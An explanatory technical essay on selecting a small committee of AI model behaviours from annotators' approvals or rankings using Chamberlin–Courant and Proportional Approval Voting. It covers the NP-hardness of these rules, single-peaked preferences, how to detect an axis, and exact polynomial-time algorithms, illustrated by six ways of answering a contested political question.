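# Single-peaked preferences and the exact selection of model behaviours by committee rules

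## Choosing a few model behaviours to represent many people

Collective alignment is the practice of asking many people how an AI model should behave and shaping the model by their answers. People disagree, so someone has to decide how to turn conflicting answers into behaviour. One approach treats the possible behaviours as candidates and the people as voters, and elects a small committee of behaviours that represents the whole group. Under the two best-known rules for choosing a representative committee, Chamberlin–Courant and Proportional Approval Voting, finding the winning committee is computationally hard in general. It can be done efficiently when preferences are single-peaked, which roughly means that all the behaviours lie on one line and each person likes a behaviour less the further it lies from their favourite.

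In this setting, a behaviour is any option that people can judge, such as a response to a prompt, a written rule, a default setting, or a reward model (a program that scores a model's responses during training). The people who judge these options are called annotators, the usual term in the AI industry.

### Why anyone would select several

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method, does not select a committee. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model that gives each response a single number, then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any number, the fitted rewards rank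 responses in the same order as the Borda count. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Responses that nearly everyone finds tolerable score higher on this measure than responses that some people love and others hate.

Such a compromise is often desirable, but a single ranking can also shut out a large minority, and this may be impossible to detect from the data used to produce it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models and two imaginary populations. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models in one order and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The second population holds ten different rankings in equal shares. For every pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so a method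 that uses only those shares must produce the same top three. That top three includes every user's favourite in the second population, but for 40% of users in the first, it consists of the three models they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues treat the top k places of a leaderboard as a committee of size k, and require that no excluded model be preferred to all k of them by more than 1/k of the users. The top three fails this test in the first population, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer every excluded model to all three. In experiments built on data from LMArena, a site where users compare the outputs of two unnamed models, the usual ranking method sometimes failed the test too.

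The evidence suggests that people's preferences differ a good deal. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 15,000 participants in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of a range of language models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which reviews this and related work, counts the finding as a reason to build models that serve a diversity of values.

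A model can still give only one response at a time, so it is natural to look for a single winner. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, a jury of personalised reward models votes on candidate responses and the user sees the winner. But developers need a short list at other points in the process. A company might offer a few default settings and let users pick. A constitution, the written principles that some developers train their models to follow, is a list of rules, and the Collective Constitutional AI project drew one from public deliberation. Developers can also train several reward models, one for each broad current of opinion, and then either match each user to the closest or sample from the mixture. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), the candidates are statements, and the process distilled free-text opinions from 100 participants into a slate of five.

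The wider programme of bringing voting theory into alignment took shape in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that drew on a workshop held in Berkeley in December 2023. Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers were already making collective choices about whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine the replies, mostly without saying so. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, had worked on such questions for decades. Conitzer and colleagues expected a principled method to make the system fairer and more widely accepted, and they warned that naive methods can yield a collective preference that runs in a circle. The paper briefly discusses committee rules as a middle way between picking one answer and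 picking at random. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that a model could present the chosen answers as bullet points in one response, to give the user an overview.

Two years on, committees are still a minor topic in this research programme. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues mostly covers the voting rules implicit in existing training methods and the ways those rules fail. It discusses sets of reward models and slates of outputs in its closing section. Halpern and colleagues also note that, unlike an ordinary election, alignment has no fixed limit on candidates, because a language model can keep generating responses. A committee rule needs a finite list of candidates drawn up in advance, which is fairly easy to provide for rules, defaults and reward models but harder for free-form responses.

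### Ballots, committees and three rules

Let m be the number of behaviours on the list, n the number of annotators, and k the number of behaviours to select. A committee is a set of k behaviours. Each annotator submits a ballot, which may be a ranking of all m behaviours or the set of behaviours the annotator approves. The profile is the collection of all n ballots.

Approval ballots require less from people than rankings do, as Lackner and Skowron (2020) point out in their textbook, *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, but they also lose information. If an annotator doesn't approve a behaviour, the ballot doesn't show whether they are indifferent to it or find it intolerable. Annotators also can't report that two behaviours are fine separately but clash when combined, which is a limitation if the behaviours are rules in a constitution.

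The simplest committee rule is approval voting (AV). Write Aᵢ for the set that annotator i approves, W for a committee, and |Aᵢ ∩ W| for the number of committee members that annotator i approves. Then

AV(W) = Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ W|,

where Σᵢ means adding up over all annotators, and the rule selects the committee with the highest total. In practice this means counting approvals and taking the top k. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (2024) describes AV as the prime example of a rule for "individual excellence", since a behaviour's count does not depend on what else is in the committee. For the same reason a majority that approves k similar behaviours can fill every place.

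Chamberlin–Courant (CC) goes to the other extreme. With approval ballots its score is the number of annotators who approve at least one member:

CC(W) = the number of annotators i for whom |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ 1.

A second or third approved member adds nothing. Chamberlin and Courant, who proposed the rule in 1983 for electing assemblies, worked with rankings. In their version each annotator is represented by whichever member they rank highest, and the committee earns more points the higher that member stands. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, write the classic form as

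CC(W) = Σᵢ max { m − rankᵢ(x) : x in W },

where rankᵢ(x) is 1 for the annotator's favourite, 2 for the next, and so on. An annotator whose favourite is in the committee contributes m − 1 points, and one whose best-placed member comes last in their ranking would contribute none. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2013), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, use an equivalent form that counts downwards: each annotator suffers a "misrepresentation" equal to the number of behaviours they rank above their representative, and the best committee has the smallest total.

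CC suits a menu, where each user needs one acceptable option and will ignore the rest. It does not account for how many people each option represents. To address this, Chamberlin and Courant proposed weighting each elected assembly member's vote by the number of people they represent. For a set of reward models, the equivalent would be to sample each model in proportion to its number of supporters.

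Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) builds the proportion into the choice of committee. An annotator contributes 1 point for the first approved member, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on:

PAV(W) = Σᵢ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), where t = |Aᵢ ∩ W|.

An annotator who approves no member contributes 0. An example from Lackner and Skowron's book helps explain why these fractions give proportional results. Of 100 voters, 66 approve the same three candidates, 33 approve a fourth and one approves a fifth, and there are three places to fill. The large group's first place adds 66 points, its second adds 66/2 = 33, and its third would add 66/3 = 22. The first place for the group of 33 adds 33 points, which is more than the large group's third would add. The large group therefore gets two places and the group of 33 gets one, in proportion to their sizes.

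All three rules belong to one family. A Thiele rule fixes a list of weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on, none of them negative, and selects the committee that maximises

Σᵢ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₜ), where again t = |Aᵢ ∩ W|.

The weights (1, 1, 1, …) give AV, (1, 0, 0, …) give CC for approval ballots, and (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) give PAV. Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer and mathematician, introduced the family in 1895. According to *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017), he suggested both PAV and the approval form of CC, and PAV got its present name when Simmons reinvented it more than a century later.

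PAV has attracted particular attention because of its guarantees. Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues (2026) note in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* that it satisfies extended justified representation, one of a family of fairness conditions under which every large enough group with shared approvals gets its share of the committee. PAV looks the better fit for a list of rules that all apply at once, or a mixture of reward models sampled equally, because a group's share then matters more than whether it has a single representative.

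### Six answers to a contested question

Suppose a user asks a model which side is right in a heated political dispute, and a developer has drafted six ways of answering:

- a: decline to discuss the matter
- b: give facts only
- c: give a balanced account of both sides
- d: give a balanced account with a slight lean
- e: state a clear opinion
- f: argue for one side only

Ten annotators say which of these they approve, and the developer wants to keep three. For each kind of ballot, the table shows how many annotators cast it and how many members of each of three possible committees those annotators approve. The last three rows give the committees' scores.

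| Ballot | Annotators | {c,d,e} | {b,c,d} | {b,d,f} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {b} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {c,d,e} | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| {c,d} | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {d} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {f} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **AV score** | | **15** | 14 | 10 |
| **PAV score** | | 9.83 | **11.5** | 10 |
| **CC score** | | 6 | 9 | **10** |

AV only requires counting the approvals for each behaviour: a has 2, b has 3, c has 5, d has 6, e has 4 and f has 1. It selects the top three, d, c and e, which have 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 approvals in total. Four of the ten annotators approve none of these three.

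Under PAV, the committee {b,c,d} earns 1 point from each of the three annotators who approve b. The four who approve {c,d,e} each contribute 1 + 1/2 for their two approved members, or 6 points in all. The annotator with {c,d} adds 1.5, the one with {d} adds 1, and the one with {f} adds nothing, for a total of 11.5. AV's choice, {c,d,e}, earns 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 1.5 + 1, or about 9.83. The next-best committee of three under PAV is {b,d,e}, with 11. PAV's choice is also close to proportional. Six of the ten annotators approve at least one of c, d and e, so their proportional share is 1.8 of the three places, and they get two.

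CC selects {b,d,f}, the only committee of three that covers all ten annotators, because one annotator approves only b, one only d and one only f. The committee therefore includes f, the answer that argues for one side only, even though just one annotator approves it. Whether f should be included depends on what the other nine think of it, which their ballots do not record. If some of them consider one-sided advocacy by a model harmful, the developer would have to remove f from the list before the vote, because nothing in the rule would exclude it afterwards.

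The ranked version of CC can give a committee partial credit even when it contains no answer the annotator approves. Suppose the annotator who approves only f ranks the six answers f, e, d, c, b, a. The best-placed member of {b,c,d} is d, in third place, so this annotator contributes 6 − 3 = 3 points, compared with 0 under the approval version. If the committee included f, the annotator would contribute 5.

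### Why the best committee is hard to find

There are only 20 ways to choose a committee of three from six behaviours, so one can check them all by hand. The number of committees of size k from m behaviours is m! / (k! (m − k)!), where m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. This number grows fast. There are 15,504 ways to choose five behaviours from 20, about 2.1 million ways to choose five from 50, and about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from 100. A computer that scores a million committees a second would take about 200 days to score all 17 trillion. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 behaviours from 200, and scoring them all would take the same computer more than three thousand times the age of the universe.

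Trying every committee is unnecessary if there is a faster method, and for AV we can simply count the approvals and sort. An algorithm is exact if it always returns a committee with the highest possible score. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If the steps grow with the cube, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight, which is tolerable. Trying every committee is exact, but when k grows along with m, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the input size.

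NP-hard problems seem to have no exact polynomial-time algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed "yes". For example, "Is there a committee with a PAV score of at least 11.5?" is in NP because anyone given the committee can add up its score. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. NP includes thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems, and despite decades of effort nobody has published an exact polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them.

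To prove that a voting rule is NP-hard to compute, one shows that a known NP-hard problem can be restated as an election. The same construction works for both CC and PAV. It starts with a network of points joined by links, where each point is a behaviour and each link is an annotator who approves only the two behaviours at its ends. A committee of k behaviours can then cover every annotator under CC only if there are k points that together touch every link. Deciding whether such points exist is the Vertex Cover problem, which is NP-hard, and Elkind and colleagues give a short proof for CC along these lines. For PAV, the network is one in which every point has exactly three links. Each committee member adds at most 3 to the score, and it adds less if it shares a link with another member, because that annotator's second approval counts for only a half. A committee therefore scores 3k only if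 no two of its members share a link. Deciding whether such a committee exists is the Independent Set problem, which is also NP-hard, and *Approval-Based Apportionment* (2019) uses it to prove that PAV is hard even in a restricted setting where people vote for parties.

Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar first proved in 2008 that CC is NP-hard with approval ballots, and Lu and Boutilier did the same in 2011 for rankings with the scores given above. Aziz and colleagues, in *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014), and Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang proved that PAV is NP-hard, using slightly different versions of the problem. Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang also proved more generally that every Thiele rule except AV is NP-hard.

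Strictly, this shows only that no exact polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. AI systems settled many famous problems in 2026, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described this one as unsolved on 28 November. On the same day, Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reported only rumours of results too dangerous to publish. The nearest published result favours the view that P ≠ NP. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), researchers had regarded the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP itself.

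NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Lackner and Skowron caution against concluding that such rules are impractical. The proofs rely on networks in which any point may link to any other, which means that an annotator may approve any two behaviours, however little they have in common. If the behaviours instead stand in a row, and anyone who approves two of them approves neighbours, the network becomes a chain. The first puzzle is then easy, because taking every second point touches every link.

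Single-peakedness is the general form of this idea. The economist Duncan Black described it in 1948 for votes on options that lie along one dimension, such as the size of a sum of money, where people tend to prefer amounts close to their ideal. The six answers fit this pattern because, when they are ordered from a (saying nothing) to f (open advocacy), every ballot in the table is an unbroken run. A single annotator could break the pattern by approving a and f but nothing between them, perhaps because they think a model should either stay out of politics or argue openly. The example is also simpler than real cases because it leaves out which side f argues for. If we added an answer that advocated the opposite side, it would not be obvious where on the line to put it, or whether one line would be enough.

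Exact polynomial-time algorithms exist for both CC and PAV when preferences are single-peaked. How useful they are for collective alignment depends on whether people's preferences over model behaviour are single-peaked, whether the feedback developers collect would reveal this, and whether computing time would be a serious obstacle without them.

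## What it means for preferences to follow one axis

An axis is a left-to-right order of the behaviours that does not define distances between them. We therefore need to state more carefully the idea that people like a behaviour less the further it lies from their favourite.

Each annotator ranks all m behaviours without ties. A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if, whenever behaviour x lies between the annotator's favourite and behaviour y, the annotator prefers x to y. A profile of rankings is single-peaked if all its rankings are single-peaked on the same axis.

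Single-peakedness only constrains how an annotator ranks behaviours on the same side of their favourite. Suppose the six answers to the political question are ordered from a to f. An annotator whose favourite is d, the balanced account with a slight lean, must prefer c to b, b to a, and e to f. They may rank c above e or e above c. Even the ranking d, c, b, a, e, f is single-peaked, although it puts everything to the left of d ahead of everything to the right.

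Elkind and colleagues prove that two other conditions are equivalent to this one. The first is that the ranking has no valley, meaning no three behaviours x, y, z in that order along the axis such that the annotator ranks y below both x and z. The second is that the annotator's top set of every size is an unbroken run of the axis, where the top set of size t contains the t behaviours they like best. The ranking d, c, e, b, a, f is single-peaked because its top sets are {d}, {c,d}, {c,d,e}, {b,c,d,e} and so on, each an unbroken run. The ranking d, b, c, e, a, f is not single-peaked because its top set of size two is {b,d}, which skips c.

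A ranking has a valley exactly when one of its top sets has a gap. If a top set has a gap, the annotator likes the behaviour in the gap less than the ones on either side, which is a valley. Conversely, if there is a valley at y, the set of behaviours the annotator ranks above y includes something on each side of y but not y, so it has a gap there. The algorithms for choosing committees rely heavily on the top-set form of the condition.

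### What an axis guarantees when choosing one option

Single-peakedness first attracted attention because it solves a problem with majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785. Suppose three annotators rank behaviours a, b and c from best to worst. The first ranks them a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so whichever behaviour a developer picks, a majority prefers another.

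Black showed that single-peaked preferences rule out such cycles. According to Elkind and colleagues, the economist Kenneth Arrow discovered the idea independently. His version, published in 1951, is essentially the no-valley condition.

If an odd number of annotators have single-peaked rankings, we can line them up by where their favourites fall on the axis and call the middle annotator's favourite c. The middle annotator and everyone further right prefer c to any behaviour on its left, and together they are a majority. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers c to any behaviour on its right. So c beats every other behaviour in a majority vote. If we remove c from all the rankings, they are still single-peaked, so one of the remaining behaviours beats all the others. Repeating this puts all the behaviours in a consistent majority order.

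For instance, if five annotators have the favourites a, b, c, e and f, then c beats each of the other answers in a majority vote even though only one annotator ranks it first. With an even number of annotators, two are in the middle, and every behaviour on the axis from one's favourite to the other's, inclusive, wins or ties each majority vote.

Choosing the median favourite also gives annotators no reason to misreport. Someone whose favourite lies to the left of the median can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which would move the result further from what they want. When preferences are unrestricted, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule that can select any of three or more options and isn't a dictatorship will sometimes reward a false report. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on machine learning from human preferences, therefore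 presents single-peaked preferences as a way around the classic impossibility theorems.

These guarantees apply to a single option. In the example with five favourites, the median is c, which may be far from what the annotators who prefer e and f want. A committee is meant to avoid this sort of outcome.

### Ties and approvals

People often have no preference between two responses, and Elkind and colleagues describe three ways to extend the definition to rankings with ties. Black allowed a tie between two behaviours on opposite sides of the favourite, but no tie for first place. Single-plateaued preferences allow ties for first place, as long as the tied behaviours form an unbroken run on the axis. The broadest definition, "possibly single-peaked", only requires that some way of breaking all the ties makes the profile single-peaked. Equivalently, for each behaviour, the set of behaviours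 an annotator likes at least as much must form an unbroken run on the axis.

The broadest version no longer rules out majority cycles. Elkind and colleagues give an example from Peter Fishburn with five annotators and the axis a, b, c. One annotator ranks the behaviours b, a, c. Two rank them c, b, a. The last two put a first and are indifferent between b and c. A majority of three to two prefers b to a, and another of three to two prefers a to c. But c beats b by two to one, with the two indifferent annotators abstaining.

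An approval ballot is a ranking with only two levels, so the broadest definition applies to it directly. A profile of approval ballots satisfies candidate interval if there is an axis on which every annotator approves an unbroken run of behaviours. Elkind and Lackner (2015), in *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, prove that this holds exactly when each annotator's ballot could have come from a strict ranking in a single-peaked profile. They also prove that it is equivalent to a condition that sounds stronger, namely that all the behaviours and annotators can be placed on a number line so that each annotator approves exactly the behaviours within some distance, which can differ between annotators. For strict rankings, by contrast, requiring everyone to rank the behaviours by distance on a number line is more demanding than requiring single-peakedness.

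### How much an axis rules out

We can count the rankings that fit a given axis by filling in a ranking from the bottom. The behaviour in last place must be one of the two ends of the axis, because anywhere else it would rank below both its neighbours. The next-to-last behaviour must then be one of the two ends of what is left. There are two choices at every step until a single behaviour remains, so an axis of m behaviours allows 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings. For four behaviours on the axis a, b, c, d, the eight that fit, of the 24 possible rankings, are abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, cbad, cbda, cdba and dcba.

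An axis restricts approval ballots less than it restricts rankings. An approval ballot fits the axis if the approved behaviours form an unbroken run, or if the annotator approves nothing. An axis of m behaviours has m(m+1)/2 unbroken runs, so m(m+1)/2 + 1 of the 2^m possible ballots fit.

| Behaviours | Rankings that fit one axis | Share of all rankings | Approval ballots that fit | Share of all approval ballots |
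|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| 4 | 8 of 24 | 33% | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| 6 | 32 of 720 | 4.4% | 22 of 64 | 34% |
| 10 | 512 of 3,628,800 | 0.014% | 56 of 1,024 | 5.5% |

These shares assume an axis fixed in advance. If we can choose the axis after seeing the ballots, any single ranking fits some axis, so we need to check whether one axis fits every ranking.

A simple test can rule this out. On any axis, one of any three behaviours lies between the other two. An annotator who liked that one least of the three would have a valley in their preferences, which single-peaked preferences can't have. So if each of the three comes last for some annotator, no single axis fits all the annotators.

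Annotators might disagree about which of three answers to the political question they like least: b (facts only), d (a balanced account with a slight lean) or f (argue for one side). One might like f least because it is partisan, and another might like b least because it is unhelpful. A third might like d least because they see a slight lean as covert persuasion and would prefer an answer that either sticks to the facts or argues openly. None of these views is strange, and if the sample includes all three annotators, no axis fits its rankings, however many other people it includes.

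Passing the test does not prove that an axis exists. Two annotators always pass, because they can put at most two behaviours last. Yet the rankings w, x, y, z and z, x, y, w share no axis. Since z and w come last, they must be the two ends. The first annotator's top two are w and x, so x must be next to w. The second's are z and x, so x must also be next to z, which is impossible on an axis with four places. In this pattern, two annotators rank three behaviours (w, y and z) in opposite orders, but both prefer a fourth (x) to the middle one (y). Elkind and colleagues report a theorem by Ballester and Haeringer that a profile of strict rankings is single-peaked exactly when it contains neither this pattern nor three behaviours that each come last of the three for some annotator.

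Passing the last-place test is enough to rule out majority cycles when the number of annotators is odd, so a lack of cycles is weak evidence for an axis. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections, but they also note that conditions which only prevent cycles can leave too little structure to compute committees efficiently.

Could a profile fit an axis by luck? Suppose 16 annotators each rank four behaviours at random, independently of each other. There are 24 ways to order four behaviours along an axis, but an axis and its mirror image admit the same rankings, so only 12 are different. A random ranking fits a given axis with probability 8/24 = 1/3, and all 16 fit it with probability (1/3)^16. The chance that they all fit at least one of the 12 axes is therefore at most

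12 × (1/3)^16 ≈ 0.00000028,

or about 3 in 10 million. This is an upper bound because some profiles fit several axes and we have counted them more than once, but the error is tiny. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, derive an exact count for four options, and for 16 rankings it falls below the bound by only about one part in 44,000. With fewer annotators luck matters much more. Their formula gives a chance of five in six for two random rankings of four options, and about 5% for five.

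Random rankings are only a baseline, because real people see the same responses and share many standards. Lackner and Lackner also study an urn model in which each ranking becomes more likely once someone has cast it. When the model is set so that the second annotator repeats the first's ranking about half the time, the probability that ten rankings of five options share an axis is at least 43%, compared with at most about one in 9 million for independent rankings. So if a few dozen complete rankings share an axis, chance is a poor explanation, but the reason may only be that most people submitted one of a few popular rankings.

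### Finding an axis from complete ballots

There are m!/2 different axes for m behaviours, which is about 1.8 million for ten behaviours and more than 10^18 for 20. We don't need to try them all, because the top-set condition turns the search into a well-understood problem about tables of zeros and ones.

The annotators' top sets can be written as a matrix with one column for each behaviour and one row for each top set of each annotator. Each row has a 1 in the column of every behaviour in the set and a 0 elsewhere. An annotator who ranks six answers contributes six rows, the first with a single 1 and the last with six. An axis is an order of the columns in which the 1s in every row are consecutive. In 1976, Booth and Lueker published a fast method that finds such an order or shows that none exists. It also gives a compact description of all the orders that work. According to Elkind and colleagues,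 the whole procedure takes on the order of m²n steps for n complete rankings of m behaviours. For 1,000 annotators and 50 behaviours, the matrix has 2.5 million entries, which is a small job for a computer.

They also describe a faster method for rankings, which takes on the order of mn steps and works from the ends of the axis inwards. Suppose three annotators rank five behaviours as follows:

- p, q, s, r, t
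- p, q, r, s, t
- q, p, r, t, s

Only t and s come last in any ranking, so they must be the ends of the axis. With those two removed, r comes last in all three rankings. The first annotator prefers both p and s to r, so r can't go next to s, where it would lie between p and s and form a valley. It must go next to t. The remaining two, p and q, can go in either order, which gives the axes t, r, p, q, s and t, r, q, p, s. If three behaviours had come last at any stage, or if two had needed the same place, there would have been no axis.

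Approval ballots are simpler, because each one needs only a single row. Elkind and Lackner show that the search then takes on the order of mn steps. Here are the six different ballots from the political example, first with the columns in an arbitrary order and then rearranged.

| Ballot | Columns d f a c b e | Columns a b c d e f |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| {b} | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
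| {c,d,e} | 1 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| {c,d} | 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| {d} | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| {f} | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

The rows with a single 1 impose no constraint. The first row requires a and b to be neighbours. The third and fourth require c, d and e to form a block in which c and d are neighbours, which leaves four possible orders: cde, dce, ecd and edc. The two blocks and f can go in any of six orders. So 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 column orders work, or 24 if we ignore mirror images. The order from saying nothing to open advocacy is one of them, and nothing in the ballots favours it over the others.

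Complete rankings usually narrow down the possible axes further. For instance, if two annotators submit exactly opposite rankings, at most one axis and its mirror image can fit the profile.

The profile remains single-peaked if we add the annotator imagined earlier, who approves only a and f, because all the ballots, including the new one, are unbroken runs on the axis b (facts only), a (declining), f (arguing for one side), c (a balanced account), d (a slight lean), e (a clear opinion). It is hard to say what quality increases along this axis, but the definition requires only that some common axis exist, and the algorithms use only the order. A developer can therefore be wrong about what divides people and still have a single-peaked profile. People's preferences may also fail to follow a scale that looks natural, such as one from cautious to outspoken.

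Adding one ballot can leave no axis that fits every ballot. Elkind and Lackner give the smallest example, the three ballots {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c}. With the columns in the order a, b, c, the rows are 1 1 0, 0 1 1 and 1 0 1, and the third has a gap. Rearranging the columns only moves the gap to another row, because one of the three behaviours must lie between the other two, and some voter approves those two without it. In the political example, a further annotator who approves b and f would create the same pattern, together with the ballots {a,b} and {a,f}. The other ballots would still fit an axis, but the profile would no longer be single-peaked under the exact definition.

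## Finding the best Chamberlin–Courant committee by moving along the axis

Once the axis is known, an algorithm can build a Chamberlin–Courant committee from left to right. When a behaviour joins at the right-hand end of a committee, the points it adds depend only on the member directly to its left, so the algorithm doesn't need to keep track of the others. Betzler and colleagues used this fact to design an exact dynamic program, which stores the answers to small problems in a table and uses them to solve larger ones.

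### Adding one member at a time

Number the behaviours 1 to m along the axis, and let sᵥ(i) be the points that annotator v contributes when behaviour i represents them. With approval ballots this is 1 or 0, and with rankings it is m minus the behaviour's rank. Let z(i, j) be the highest score of any committee that has j members and whose rightmost member is behaviour i. Betzler and colleagues minimise misrepresentation, but Elkind and colleagues give the same program in terms of scores:

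z(i, 1) = Σᵥ sᵥ(i)

z(i, j) = max over p < i of { z(p, j − 1) + gain(p, i) }

gain(p, i) = Σᵥ max { 0, sᵥ(i) − sᵥ(p) }

The first line covers committees with a single member. The second takes each behaviour p that could come just before i in the committee, and adds i to the best committee of j − 1 members that ends at p. This raises the score by the extra points that i is worth over p, summed over the annotators who prefer i to p. Every committee has a rightmost member, so the winning score is the largest value of z(i, k) over all i. If the program records which p gave each maximum, we can trace the winning committee's members back from that largest value.

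The gain depends only on the scores of i and p, although an annotator's representative might be any of the earlier members. This is enough because preferences are single-peaked. Suppose annotator v prefers i to p. Then v's favourite must lie to the right of p, because otherwise p would either be the favourite or lie between the favourite and i, and v would prefer p to i. So v prefers p to everything further left, which means p was already v's representative. Switching to i therefore adds exactly sᵥ(i) − sᵥ(p).

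If v does not prefer i to p, the committee already contains something v likes at least as much as i. Adding i changes nothing for v, and the formula correctly adds zero.

The argument is shorter with approval ballots, because anyone who approves i but not p approves an unbroken run to the right of p, and so approves none of the earlier members. Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, prove the same step for rankings with ties. The proof relies on the order of each annotator's preferences, not the size of the scores, so the scores can differ between annotators. A developer could therefore give extra weight to annotators from groups underrepresented in the sample and still use the algorithm.

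Without an axis, the program can count the same annotator twice. Suppose five annotators approve {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3}, {1,3} and {4}, and the committee has three places. No axis fits these ballots. Behaviour 1 satisfies three annotators, and behaviour 2 adds the one who approves {2,3}. The program then counts two more for behaviour 3, because two annotators approve 3 but not 2, even though behaviour 1 already satisfies both. It gives {1,2,3} a score of 6 and selects it, but {1,2,3} satisfies only four annotators, while {1,2,4} satisfies all five.

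### The program on the six answers

The table below gives every value of z for the six answers to the political question and the ten approval ballots. The letter in brackets is the member directly to the left in the best committee.

| Rightmost member | One member | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (decline) | 2 | – | – |
| b (facts only) | 3 | 3 (a) | – |
| c (balanced) | 5 | 8 (b) | 8 (b) |
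| d (slight lean) | 6 | 9 (b) | 9 (b or c) |
| e (clear opinion) | 4 | 7 (b) | 9 (d) |
| f (one side only) | 1 | 7 (d) | **10** (d) |

The first column is the number of approvals. To find the best pair ending in d, the program compares three options. Putting a before d gives 2 + 6 = 8 points, and putting b before it gives 3 + 6 = 9. Putting c before it gives only 5 + 1 = 6, because all but one of the people who approve d also approve c.

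For three members ending in f, the options are 3 + 1 with b as the neighbour, 8 + 1 with c, 9 + 1 with d and 7 + 1 with e. The best is 10, the highest score in the last column. Tracing back from f leads to d and then to b, so the winning committee is {b,d,f}, the one we found earlier by checking for full coverage.

The table also contains the best smaller committees. The best pair is {b,d}, which satisfies nine of the ten annotators, one fewer than the best committee of three. A developer who has doubts about including f can therefore see that leaving it out would mean satisfying one fewer annotator.

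### Running time

Betzler and colleagues show that the program takes on the order of nm² steps. Most of these steps go into calculating the gains, because the program must go through all n annotators for each pair of behaviours. With 1,000 annotators and 200 behaviours, there are 19,900 pairs and about 20 million comparisons. Filling in the table for a committee of 20 takes less than a million more. An ordinary computer can do all this in seconds, whereas trying every committee would be infeasible.

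Sornat and colleagues found a faster method by treating the problem as route-finding. Each committee corresponds to a route from one end of the axis to the other that stops at exactly k behaviours. The weights of the steps follow a regular pattern, so known route-finding algorithms can skip most of the comparisons. The running time then grows almost in proportion to nm, the size of the profile. This speed requires that the axis be known or that at least one annotator submit a ranking without ties. Otherwise, finding the axis can take nm² operations, which cancels the advantage.

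Lassota and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules*, still call the original program a classic. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) uses the faster method of Sornat and colleagues as one step in choosing k rankings to summarise a larger collection.

### Putting the worst-off annotator first

CC maximises a total, so it can leave a few people badly represented if this helps enough others. Betzler and colleagues introduced an egalitarian version, which scores a committee by the satisfaction of its least satisfied annotator:

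min over v of max { sᵥ(x) : x in W }.

This is also NP-hard in general, but on single-peaked profiles it is even easier than the original rule. Suppose we want every annotator to have a representative among their top three behaviours. Each annotator's top three form an unbroken run of the axis, so we need to pick k behaviours so that every run contains at least one of them.

A greedy algorithm does this by moving along the axis from left to right. Whenever it reaches the last behaviour in the run of an annotator who has no representative yet, it adds that behaviour to the committee. The committee needs some behaviour from this run, and the last is the best choice because every other unrepresented annotator's run ends there or further right. Any of those runs that contains an earlier behaviour from this run therefore also contains the last one.

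If the algorithm adds more than k behaviours, no committee of size k can include a behaviour from every annotator's run. Each annotator who forced an addition has a run that starts after the previous addition, so these runs don't overlap and any committee needs a separate member for each. One pass takes on the order of nm steps. To find the best guarantee, we can repeat the pass with the top two, the top four and so on.

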